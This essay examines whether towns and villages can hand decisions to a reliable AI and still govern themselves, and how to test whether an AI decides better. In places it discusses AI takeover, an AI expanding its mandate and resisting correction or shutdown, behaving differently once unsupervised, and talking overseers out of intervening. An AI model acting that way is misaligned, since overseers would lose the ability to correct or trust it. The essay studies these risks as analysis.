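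Two people can disagree about whether the process counts as part of the outcome and still agree about every flood plan. Dietrich and List stress that theories can support the same verdicts for different reasons. Suppose one resident thinks that self-government is a good worth 10 points, and another thinks that residents have a claim to decide, which lapses when the AI's plan is more than 10 points better. Both would leave the decision to the residents if the AI's plan were 8 points better and give it to the AI if the plan were 12 points better. If the AI took over anyway at 8 points, the first would think the town had lost something valuable, while the second would think someone had wronged her.

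The villagers whose AI gave them a few suitable moral problems to decide each year can make the same complaint. If their deciding is a good to be promoted, the AI has served them well and might do better by finding them more satisfying problems. But if they had a claim to decide, the AI gave them only part of what they were already owed and treated it as a gift.

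## Whether people can hand decisions to an AI and still govern themselves

The resident who had a claim to decide her town's flood plan could also give up that claim, just as people can release one another from promises. After a proper debate, the residents could vote, with equal votes, to let the AI plan for them. They would get the better plan without having the decision taken away from them. This seems to satisfy both those who care about results and those who care about process, but how much of the process it keeps depends on what the residents hand over and whether they can take it back.

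### Choosing whether to choose

When Maya lets an AI order her dinner, she makes a higher-order choice, a choice about who will make her other choices. If the AI only advises her, she still places the order herself. If she appoints it as her agent, it orders without asking, but she can still stop it. In *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy*, Flanagan contrasts agents with trustees. A lawyer, who is an agent, may not sue without the client's consent, but a trustee may sell a beneficiary's property over her objections. The trustee must still answer to a court. An AI that Maya could never dismiss and that answered to nobody would therefore have more power over her dinners than a trustee has over a beneficiary's property.

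As long as Maya can cancel the arrangement, she can keep the choices that express something about her, such as what to serve on her father's birthday, and leave the rest to the AI. Nobody has marked her as incompetent, since she appointed the AI herself. That is still true if she gives up the power to cancel, but she can then no longer take back choices like the birthday menu.

People may lose something by handing over decisions, even if they consent. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an employer who tells his assistant to make important decisions he would normally make himself. The assistant doesn't wrong him by making them. But the employer may still feel that something is missing because he didn't make the decisions, even if he would have decided the same way.

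Suppose Nora hired an AI to manage her life when she was 30, and told it to ignore any objections she made later. She had a good reason, because people who overrule a reliable AI usually make things worse. A man going to a party might similarly give a friend his car keys and tell her not to return them before morning, whatever he says. If he demands them at midnight, she may refuse, because she is following his sober judgement rather than his drunken one. But Nora is as sober at 34 as she was at 30, so it is hard to see why her earlier judgement should count for more. A mortgage she signed at 30 would still bind her because the bank relied on it when lending her money, but the AI has lent her nothing.

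### Elected delegates and elected monarchs

A village can't give up its claim in quite the way Nora can. If the farmers vote 21 to 19 to hand the channel to the AI for good, the 21 give up their own votes, those of the other 19, and the future votes of the village's children. Democratic theorists have long faced the same problem with elected dictators, and Flanagan thinks it is half of a dilemma for proceduralists.

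In Flanagan's main example, a narrow majority of citizens oppose a bill on a question such as the treatment of animals, and so do a narrow majority of the legislators they elected. After long reflection and many discussions with their voters, a few of the opposing legislators conclude that the public interest requires the bill, and their votes pass it. Flanagan thinks these legislators may have acted democratically. Edmund Burke defended this kind of independence in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work.

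If democracy requires an equal say over the content of laws, these legislators acted undemocratically, because they had more influence than ordinary citizens. They would have to be delegates who carry out the majority's settled wishes. Flanagan finds another view in the early work of the political scientist Robert Dahl, that democracy requires an equal say over *how* to make laws. On this view, the legislators did nothing undemocratic if citizens want representatives who think for themselves. But citizens might equally want a single ruler, re-elected every few years, who makes all the laws alone. So a proceduralist has to either reject independent legislators as undemocratic or accept such a ruler as democratic.

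A village's farmers could elect an AI as their ruler and still govern themselves if self-government requires only an equal say over procedures. If it requires an equal say over laws, the AI could draft schedules but could never defy a settled majority.

Christiano and others have proposed a compromise: citizens choose the aims of policy and legislators choose the means. An AI that works out a schedule from aims the farmers have voted for fits this compromise. Flanagan objects that how far a society should protect animals is itself a question about aims, so the legislators in his example still act wrongly under the compromise. He also objects that it ignores citizens' democratic stake in the means. Suppose the farmers all want a new sluice, and nearly all of them would rather borrow the money than pay a levy. If the AI imposes the levy, or tosses a coin between the two, many of them would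 object that this was their decision too.

Flanagan himself argues that democracy involves good decisions as well as political equality, and that representatives may sometimes sacrifice some equality for a better law. This lets him accept the animal bill and still reject the monarch. It gives the farmers less protection from a reliable AI, whose laws would nearly always be better. Only the loss of equality would count against electing the AI, and Flanagan doesn't say how much better its laws must be to outweigh that loss.

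### Voting to stop voting

Charles (2013), in *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review*, argues that proceduralists can reject an elected dictator without judging the dictator's laws. He separates ordinary decisions, such as setting a minimum wage, from decisions that change how people will decide in future. A citizen who dislikes the minimum wage has a reason to accept it, because she had an equal vote. She doesn't have that reason to obey the dictator's laws, because the vote that installed him abolished equal voting.

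Charles therefore thinks a majority may give its power away only under three conditions:

- The issue must be one that people can legitimately settle by something other than a majority vote.
- The new procedure must be fair.
- It must also suit the kind of decision. Tossing a coin is fair, for example, but it is no way to try someone for murder.

A dictator takes over every issue, including those that only a majority may settle. His arbitrary will is not a fair procedure and is unsuited to many of the questions he would decide. Charles thinks a constitutional court that rules only on basic rights can meet all three conditions. The conditions apply only when a simple majority can't undo the transfer, so a village that can dismiss its AI by majority vote at any meeting needs no special justification for appointing it.

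A permanent AI ruler would meet these conditions better than a dictator would. It could be impartial, and it could ignore friendships and grudges, which Charles considers one mark of a suitable procedure. He says suitability is about process, but some of his examples suggest it is also about accuracy. He thinks doctors who disagree about a treatment shouldn't toss a coin, and the obvious reason is that a coin ignores the evidence about what would cure the patient. If suitability is partly about accuracy, a reliable AI is highly suitable.

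Most of the case against the AI then depends on the condition that some issues belong to the majority. Charles suggests that these are questions about the general interest, while a majority may hand over questions about individual rights. On that view, the farmers could permanently give the AI their criminal trials but not their irrigation budget. Following Donahue's objection, the people might instead keep the large moral questions. Charles offers his division only as an illustration and doesn't argue for it, so anyone who wants to rule out an elected AI still has to explain which issues a majority may never give away.

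### Approving what nobody can follow

Slater imagines an AI called Landru that designs laws using data about everyone's wishes and values. Its laws are so good that politicians start copying them. Eventually one politician departs from its advice, with bad results. The angry public votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically, and from then on it makes all policy.

Slater accepts that Landru might govern better than elected politicians and respond faster to public opinion, but he thinks the public has lost its autonomy. He relies on Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people decide what is valuable and live by decisions that make them responsible for how their lives go. Slater extends this view to whole societies and concludes that a people must authorize the important decisions about its common life. He thinks one referendum is not enough, because autonomy extends over a long period.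 He doesn't say how often people must vote, but wants them to have more than an occasional say.

Slater argues that people must also know what they are authorizing, because they can't be responsible for a policy if they are completely ignorant of what it is and of the reasons for it. So the public can't authorize Landru's laws if nobody can find out how Landru reached them. He would let an AI draft laws if it could explain them and the public then had a say, perhaps by voting. Not everyone has to understand the explanation, as long as some people do and explain it to the rest.

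This probably doesn't rule out every decision that is too complicated for people to follow, because they can sometimes understand what a plan will do without understanding the calculation behind it. Suppose the AI's flood plan calls for a wall by the station and lets the river spread over the football pitch. The residents can understand what it will cost, whose cellars it protects and what happens if it fails, even if no engineer can reproduce the calculation showing that it is the best plan. They know roughly as much as a patient who agrees to an operation, and that is probably enough. But if the plan consists of 4,000 small changes to rents, permits and bus routes, and nobody can say what their combined effect will be, residents who vote for it don't know what they are agreeing to.

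The residents could still vote to trust the AI with such plans because its earlier ones worked. That would be an informed decision about the AI, but not about any of the plans. Slater allows that approving a general direction may sometimes be enough. If he insisted on more, the residents would have to do without some of the AI's best plans, and people whose homes flooded as a result might think other people's autonomy wasn't worth the damage.

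### A superintelligence with a limited mandate

The most careful version of the proposal would give the AI a limited job and let people end the arrangement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes such a case, in which an AI far more capable than any human institution has authority over a single area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Ordinary governments keep all other powers. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job.

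He tests this arrangement on six requirements and finds failures on all of them, four of which he calls structural, meaning that they come from the gap in ability itself:

| Requirement | What goes wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the AI's reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People lack the practical ability to stop it interfering | Structural, needs new theory |
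| Limited scope | Its responsibilities keep growing | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its performance | Depends on technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | It could resist if it wanted to | Depends on technical progress |

Rost thinks theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor, check inflation and appoint someone else. These checks work separately, so if one is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that the checks fail together when the overseers can't understand what they oversee.

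His account of how a limited mandate grows is persuasive, because nobody has to break any rules. Legislators see the AI doing well and give it more to do. In a crisis it goes beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because it worked. The mandate's limits are also vague, since a treaty on fishing affects ports, wages and food prices. The Romans sometimes gave one man emergency powers for up to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus is supposed to have resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that a man with these powers lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't.

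The superintelligence's failure on four of Rost's six requirements means less than it seems to. Rost treats every requirement as necessary, though he admits that existing institutions don't fully meet all six. The superintelligence fails on resilience largely because he imagines a single AI, and he accepts that several AIs checking one another might do better. He also considers the objection that requirements drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn such a ruler, and replies that they give varied results for courts, central banks and other existing bodies. Those results show that the requirements can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could have passed.

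Legitimacy fails only if people cannot understand the AI's reasons even when it reveals them. Rost expects that they won't, because he thinks an AI restricted to reasoning people could follow would lose its advantage. But people can sometimes easily check an answer that would have been hard to find. Nobody in the village could search ten million possible schedules, yet any farmer can see that the one the AI found leaves no field dry. Nobody can check a treaty this way if its effects will take fifty years to appear, so Rost's worry is much stronger there.

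He also moves too quickly from superior ability to domination. The farmers can open a gate by hand without being cleverer than their AI, but they need to know when to open it, and a very capable AI might talk them out of it. Pettit's conditions of control require that people can actually use their power to contest a decision.

If we assume the AI is reliable, much of Rost's concern about accountability disappears, because that concern is about whether overseers would notice bad results. The problem of domination remains, and so does the idea that communities have reason to run their own affairs even when someone else would do it better.

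### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. Diella was already helping people use the government's online services. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about who wins public contracts, and that this would keep corruption out of them. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. When he announced the appointment, the government did not explain what human oversight there would be.

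Albanians re-elected Rama's party in May, but they did not vote to hand these decisions to an AI. Rama appointed Diella four months later. In Flanagan's terms, an elected representative was using his own judgement about procedure, and voters could still remove him. So the appointment looks much more like hiring an agent than electing a monarch, although the agent answers to Rama and not directly to the public.

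If officials write the criteria for a contract and can cancel the award, Diella is closer to an adviser than its title suggests. If nobody can cancel the award, Diella has more power over that contract than most human ministers would. On Slater's view, the public would also need to know the criteria and understand roughly how Diella applied them. A corrupt official could still write the criteria to suit a friend's company, even if the system applying them were incorruptible.

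### Shared and surrendered control

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether AIs that gained a great deal of power would thereby take it from people. He is concerned with AIs that seize power, but his distinctions also help when people hand it over. He distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* someone. One person can gain power to do things without taking it from others. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich can do more than before, and so can the patients. Having power over someone need not disempower her either. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

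Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power. AIs could dominate them by holding illegitimate power over them. People could lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, which he calls incapacitation. Or humanity could lose its influence over how civilisation develops, which he calls disenfranchisement. One of these can happen without the others. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AIs use the rest of the galaxy as they like. Bentham's Bulldog suggested a similar outcome as a reassurance. Bales regards it as a case of disenfranchisement but leaves open how bad it would be.

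The farmers could likewise have more water, more free time and better lives than before, yet have no say in what becomes of their valley. Whether they have shared control or surrendered it depends on whether their decisions could still change what the AI does. They share control if they set its aims, approve its larger plans and can take back any issue they choose. Dahl's later work seems to give citizens the right to take issues back, and he warned that "what begins as delegation might end as alienation."

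This can happen even if the farmers vote every year on whether to keep the AI. After 20 votes in favour, perhaps nobody remembers how to run the channel, and voting against the AI would mean losing the harvest. The farmers could remain able to dismiss the AI by running the channel themselves one summer in five. If they would lose three crops in a summer and the AI would lose one, they would lose two extra crops every five years by doing this.

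## What would show that an AI decides better

Before the farmers vote on whether to keep their AI for another year, they will want to know how good its decisions are. Under the reliable-AI assumption, its decisions are better than the farmers' own. Outside a thought experiment, somebody has to check whether this is true, and how they can check depends on what the AI is deciding.

People can check some decisions against later events. If the AI closes a gate because it expects the channel to run dry by 10 August, the farmers can wait and see whether it does. No later event will settle other questions, such as whether a contract obliges a landlord to mend a barn, so the best check is whether experts agree with the AI's answer. Sometimes people dispute the standard itself, as the farmers do when they argue about who should go short in a drought. A flood plan can involve all three kinds of question,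 because it depends on how much rain will fall, what planning law allows, and whose cellars matter most.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the AI has made 300 decisions that events could check, and got every one right. It might still make mistakes and have been lucky so far. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through all 300 without a mistake is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. That is about 5% if p is 1%, and about 0.2% if p is 2%. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because an AI that erred more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the AI errs less than 1% of the time, which also depends on what people had reason to think beforehand.)

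If an AI has made no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper bound on its error rate, at 95% confidence. To bring that bound down to 0.1%, the AI would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake. The record of the AI that forecast the water for 20 summers is much weaker than it seems. Even if it had never been wrong, 20 cases would only rule out error rates above about 14%.

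Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the farmers make mistakes. If they make them in 5% of such cases, the AI's record shows that it does better. If they make them in 0.5%, the record doesn't show this, although the AI may still be better. The bound also treats all mistakes alike. If the AI would do something disastrous once in every 1,000 decisions, it would probably get through 300 without doing so.

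### How a good record can mislead

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Three hundred good decisions in wet years are poor evidence of how the AI will decide in a drought. Putting the AI in charge also changes the conditions, because people adapt to it. Farmers who learn that it sends extra water to dry-looking fields may let their fields look dry. An AI that behaved well while people could overrule it might also behave differently once they can't, and no number of supervised decisions can rule this out.

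The cases may also not be independent. If the AI waters 300 fields in one week based on a single temperature forecast, its successes are closer to one case than to 300. Asking other AIs to check its work helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 92 mistakes that one AI grader made on a set of health questions with three other AI graders' verdicts on the same material. Those verdicts repeated the mistake 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if the graders' errors were independent.

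A harder problem is that nobody sees the results of the options not taken. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and 105 of the 700 fail to return to court. An AI would also release 700, but 100 of them would be people the judges jailed. Of the 600 whom both would release, 60 failed to return. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have failed to return, because they were in jail, so the AI's total could be anywhere from 60 to 160. The AI does better than the judges only if fewer than 45 of those 100 would have failed to return, and the court's records can't show whether that is true.

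If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, what happened to the people a lenient judge released gives some indication of what would have happened to similar people a strict judge jailed, had they been released. This comparison doesn't help with defendants whom every judge would jail.

Some comparisons depend less on the missing results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes work from 2018 by Jon Kleinberg and others, who compared judges' release decisions with an algorithm's estimates of risk, mainly the risk of failing to appear. Judges released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. Researchers can check the algorithm's estimates against what happened to the risky defendants whom judges released, so this is fairly good evidence that judges misjudge those cases. The review also cites a 2024 analysis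 by Rambachan, which found that letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges make systematic mistakes works better than leaving every case to the judges.

### Forecasting contests

The most trustworthy tests have the AI predict events that haven't happened yet. *AI Forecasting in 2026* points out that when a test uses past events, information about the answer can leak into the AI's research.

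Between January and April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten of its best human forecasters with a team of ten AI bots on 99 questions, on topics such as petrol prices and car deliveries. It chose the bots for their results on other questions in the same contest. When the answer to a yes-or-no question was "yes", the bots' score was 100 × ln(the bots' probability ÷ the humans' probability), so a negative score means the humans did better. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), which is roughly like giving 59.3% to something that happened when the humans gave it 60%. A year earlier the bots had scored −20.03, roughly like giving it 49%.

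*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the next contest, a human lead that was again far too small to be statistically significant, though the top four individuals were all human. Metaculus warned after the spring contest that such a result does not show that the two sides are equal, since 99 questions are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either.

Other results look better for AI. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best and the contest covers only four months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that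 several AIs had probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, on the institute's own test.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the human forecasts in that test date from 2024 and come from people who worked mostly alone and seldom updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. Good Judgment also suspects that some AIs mostly copy the prediction-market prices they are shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters in the test and found none that clearly beat those prices after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat them either. Still, an AI that repeats the views of human bettors has not shown that it judges better than people.

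By the end of 2026 the best AIs seem to forecast about as well as the best people over a few months. But the reliable-AI assumption only compares an AI with the people who would otherwise decide. The farmers are not professional forecasters, so an AI that matches professionals probably forecasts better than the farmers do.

A town choosing a flood plan needs to know what will happen if it builds the wall. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a newsletter post from 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Even a correct answer can mislead. Towns that build walls may flood more often than towns that don't, because they build them where the river is dangerous. To test whether AIs can tell causes from such correlations, the institute is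 using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what the other option would have led to, which is impossible with a real town.

### Questions only experts can check

In a Stanford study, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing whether each came from a colleague or an AI. The professors preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). Blind comparison is a better test than measuring how often an AI agrees with an expert, because measuring agreement would count every improvement on the expert as a mistake.

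The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because they all come from the same 40 questions and 16 professors. The AIs were also acting as tutors, and a professor may prefer an explanation because it is clearer. Clarity matters less when the answer decides whether somebody keeps her home.

Good writing can also hide bad reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had several AIs sit the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Some of their rulings looked professional enough to convince a layperson, but the examiners found basic errors. The AIs got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. Another AI also marked the papers, and its marks were far from the examiners'. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now well out of date, but the result still shows why the markers must be people who can spot the errors. If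 an AI came to reason about law better than any professor, professors might no longer be able to tell its best arguments from its most convincing mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that it was right.

### When people dispute the standard

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment in which 61 American federal judges had decided which state's law applied to an imaginary car accident. The cases varied in where the accident happened, which side seemed more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a firm rule or a looser standard, as *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains. Under Wyoming's rule, for example, the law of the place of the accident applies. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges, according to Computertrends'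 *AI jako soudce*.

Posner and Saran don't think this shows that GPT-5 decided better. In their view, the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They had argued the same way about an older model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had also decided. They found that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant seemed did not, though it had some influence on the judges. The American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes their reason for thinking that GPT did worse: it decided much as law students do, and students are not better judges than professionals.

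That reason holds only if the professionals' way of judging is better, which is the point in dispute. The car accident cases also support the judges less than Posner and Saran suggest. Computertrends reports that the judges did not favour the more sympathetic side in those cases, so sympathy doesn't explain why they departed from the law so often. Some of the departures were probably mistakes. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, mentions that the judges sometimes made factual or legal errors.

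Another 10,000 cases would not settle whether GPT-5 decides better. Even if it applied the law correctly in all of them, someone who thinks a good judge sometimes bends a rule would still count some of those rulings as wrong. Different AIs can also be consistent and still reach opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study that asked five AI systems whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A court that appointed either system would therefore largely determine the outcome of these cases in advance.

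### Doubt that looks like a value

People often defend a human process by saying that the AI may be wrong. That defence rests on the process's instrumental value in avoiding mistakes, so it weakens as evidence of the AI's reliability grows.

Suppose the farmers keep the power to overrule the AI only as a safeguard, and that they would catch half of its mistakes but wrongly overrule 2% of its good decisions. If every mistake does equal harm, the safeguard prevents more harm than it causes only while the AI errs in more than about 3.8% of cases. After 77 independent decisions without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence bound on the AI's error rate falls below that figure. A farmer who still wants the power must fear a rare disaster or changed conditions, or have a reason unrelated to mistakes.

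The defence will weaken faster for some questions than for others. A few years of results may be enough to weaken it for water forecasts. A longer record won't weaken it on the question of who should get less water in a drought unless the farmers first agree on a standard for judging that record.

Doubt can also distort thought experiments. Suppose a resident is told to take it as certain that the town's flood plan would score 80 and the AI's 90. She agrees, but still reacts as if the AI's plan had a one in five chance of going wrong and scoring 30. That gives the AI's plan an average score of 78 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30), so she prefers the town's. She may then conclude that having the town decide is worth more than 10 points to her, when it may be worth nothing.

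She can test this by imagining stronger evidence. If her reluctance shrinks as the AI's record grows from 30 good plans to 3,000, at least part of it was doubt. She can also imagine looking back after 20 years in which the AI's plan worked in every flood. If she still thinks the town should have made the decision, she probably objects to the process, though she might be worried about the next 20 years.

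Close calls are another good test, because neither a person nor an AI can judge a case more accurately if it could go either way. Posner said of such cases in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His preference can't be based on accuracy, but it might still be instrumental if he values the argument because it improves the law.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone impressed by an AI's rainfall forecasts may feel no reluctance about letting it choose which street to flood, and conclude that she never cared who decided. Doubt about the standard can also mislead people. A lawyer who objects to GPT-5 as a judge may think he wants a human judge when he really wants one who knows when to bend a rule, and an AI that did so might satisfy him.

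## How people judge human and algorithmic procedures

A resident can test her reluctance to let an AI decide by imagining stronger and stronger evidence that it decides better and seeing whether the reluctance fades. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on which procedures people find fair, first with judges and managers as the deciders and later with algorithms. Their results don't settle which procedures are fair, but they can show whether people care about anything besides getting a good result.

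### A say that comes too late

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes. Under one procedure, each side presented its own evidence to a judge, while under another, the court collected the evidence. The judge gave the verdict in both cases, but in the first the disputants controlled much of what the judge heard. Thibaut and Walker called this process control, to distinguish it from decision control, which is power over the verdict. People in their experiments tended to find the first procedure fairer, even if they lost.

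Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control mainly because it helped them get the verdict they deserved. If that were the whole explanation, nobody would value a chance to speak after the decision. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) tested this. Psychologists call a chance to speak "voice" even if it cannot influence the result. In the experiment, the experimenter set a goal for a task that 179 undergraduates were about to do. Some could give their opinion before he set it, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all.

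The students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke only afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling more in control explained only part of why speaking made the procedure seem fairer. Lind, Kanfer and Earley concluded that people also value the chance to speak for reasons unrelated to influence, perhaps because being invited shows that the decision-maker takes them seriously.

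Alternatively, the students may have valued voice partly for what it might lead to, even though it could no longer affect this goal. Speaking up after a decision sometimes works in ordinary life, so they may have kept a faint hope that the goal would change. They may also have thought that an experimenter who asked for their views would treat them decently for the rest of the session.

The experiment also suggests that people can find a procedure fairer because of a hearing that cannot change the decision, which is a problem for the view that a hearing is worthless once the official has signed the refusal. George Eldridge might well feel better treated after talking for ten minutes to an official who had already stopped his benefits. But a work goal in a laboratory matters much less than a disability payment, and he might be furious if he found out that the refusal was already signed.

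People may not need to speak to think a procedure is fair. In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly want the relief of expressing themselves. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, an agency that invites statements from every claimant may seem fairer even to those who send nothing.

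### Fair treatment and support for authority

The psychologist Tom Tyler extended this research from single disputes to people's relations with the police, the courts and the government. He argues that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities have a right to make and enforce it, and that they judge this partly by how fairly the authorities behave. His four norms of fair behavior are voice, neutrality, respect, and trustworthiness, by which he means caring about the interests of the people affected. An AI could in principle give people a voice and treat them neutrally. It can also be polite, but people disagree about whether it can respect or care about anyone.

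Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution behind it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. So a man whose benefits stop after a fair hearing may be unhappy about losing the money and still think well of the agency.

*The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) combined 69 samples, with 50,814 respondents in total, from studies published between 1981 and 2021. People who thought that political authorities acted more fairly tended to have more favourable political attitudes, such as trust in officials or approval of their decisions. The average correlation was about .43, which means that perceived fairness and political attitudes shared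 about 18% of their variation. However, the studies varied greatly, and Gulevich and colleagues detected publication bias.

A correlation of this kind doesn't show that fair procedures cause support. Someone who voted for the mayor may think her meetings are fair because he likes her. A good harvest could also make people think better of both the meetings and the mayor. Some of the studies avoided real politicians by describing an imaginary decision, and they found almost the same correlation. But even when everyone reads the same description, more trusting readers may give higher ratings for both fairness and approval.

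A better test is to vary the procedure at random and see whether attitudes change. Gulevich and colleagues left out such experiments unless they also asked people how fair they found the procedure. Police forces have run these experiments at roadside checks, with mixed results. In Queensland, drivers thought better of officers who followed a script meant to be courteous and informative. A similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied, possibly because officers there were already polite and the new routine interfered with that. Fairer procedures plausibly increase support, but the large correlation is not good evidence of how much.

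### Human and algorithmic deciders

Most experiments on how people judge algorithms ask participants to imagine something like applying for a job. One group reads that a manager makes the decision and another that an algorithm does, while the rest of the story stays the same. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies comparing humans and algorithms in hiring and other personnel decisions, with 24,578 participants. On average, people thought algorithms were less fair than humans, trusted them less, and were less attracted to employers that used them.

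Moritz (2025), in *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, reports modest negative correlations between having an algorithm decide and people's ratings of the decision's fairness (−.13) and their trust (−.20). If we picked one person at random from those who read about an algorithm and one from those who read about a manager, the person who read about the manager would give the higher fairness rating about 57% of the time and report more trust about 61% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the kind of decider made no difference.

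The studies behind these averages also disagree a good deal. If the true effects on fairness follow a bell curve with the spread Moritz reports, more than a quarter of them favour the algorithm. So people don't uniformly dislike decisions by algorithms.

People reacted worse to algorithms that decided alone than to those that only supported a human decision-maker. Across all the reactions in the analysis, the average correlation was −.16 when the algorithm decided alone and −.04, which is not clearly different from zero, when it supported a human. People also reacted worse when an algorithm made a decision about them than when they worked with it themselves. These findings fit the view that people care about control, but they would also make sense if people expected a human to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

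Other differences were too small to be sure of. People reacted about equally badly to algorithms that conducted interviews and to ones that sorted applications, although interviews seem to need more human understanding. Reactions also didn't clearly differ between decisions that affected the person a lot and those that affected them a little. Whether the story called the decider "AI", an "algorithm" or "automation" made no significant difference.

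An earlier analysis by the same team, *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2023), covered 21 studies with 7,818 participants. It too found that people thought algorithms less fair than humans, and also more of a threat. The reactions varied between cultures, but not with participants' average age or the share of women in a study. The two analyses probably share many of their studies, so the later one, whose literature search ran until March 2025, is better seen as an update than as independent confirmation.

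Neither result shows how much people value the process itself. The comparisons in the larger analysis do not include the algorithm's accuracy, and someone may rate an algorithm as unfair only because they expect it to overlook their best qualities. The −.13 therefore reflects both objections to the process and doubts about accuracy, in unknown proportions.

### How much human involvement is enough?

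Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, come closer to separating the two. They asked 1,598 Americans about three kinds of public decision: where to send police, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four ways of deciding, then rated its fairness and likely accuracy from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
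|---|---|---|
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who uses an algorithm but always does her own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm, which no human can overrule | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred a human who uses an algorithm and also does her own analysis. They expected her to be the most accurate, and this explains a considerable part of why they rated her fairer than a human without an algorithm. Their fairness ratings therefore depended partly on the results they expected.

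The low fairness rating of the algorithm deciding alone is harder to explain this way. Participants expected it to be about as accurate as the human but rated it a quarter of a point less fair. The gap stayed about the same when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for the accuracy ratings. This is fairly good evidence that some people object to algorithms deciding alone for reasons other than mistakes.

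This result is weaker evidence about a reliable AI. The participants thought the two deciders were about equally accurate, whereas a reliable AI is assumed to decide better. Nobody told them how accurate either one was, and their accuracy ratings may not have captured all their doubts. A participant could expect the algorithm to make as many mistakes as a human but worry that its mistakes would be stranger or impossible to correct. The gap is also small, and even the algorithm on its own scored above the middle of the scale.

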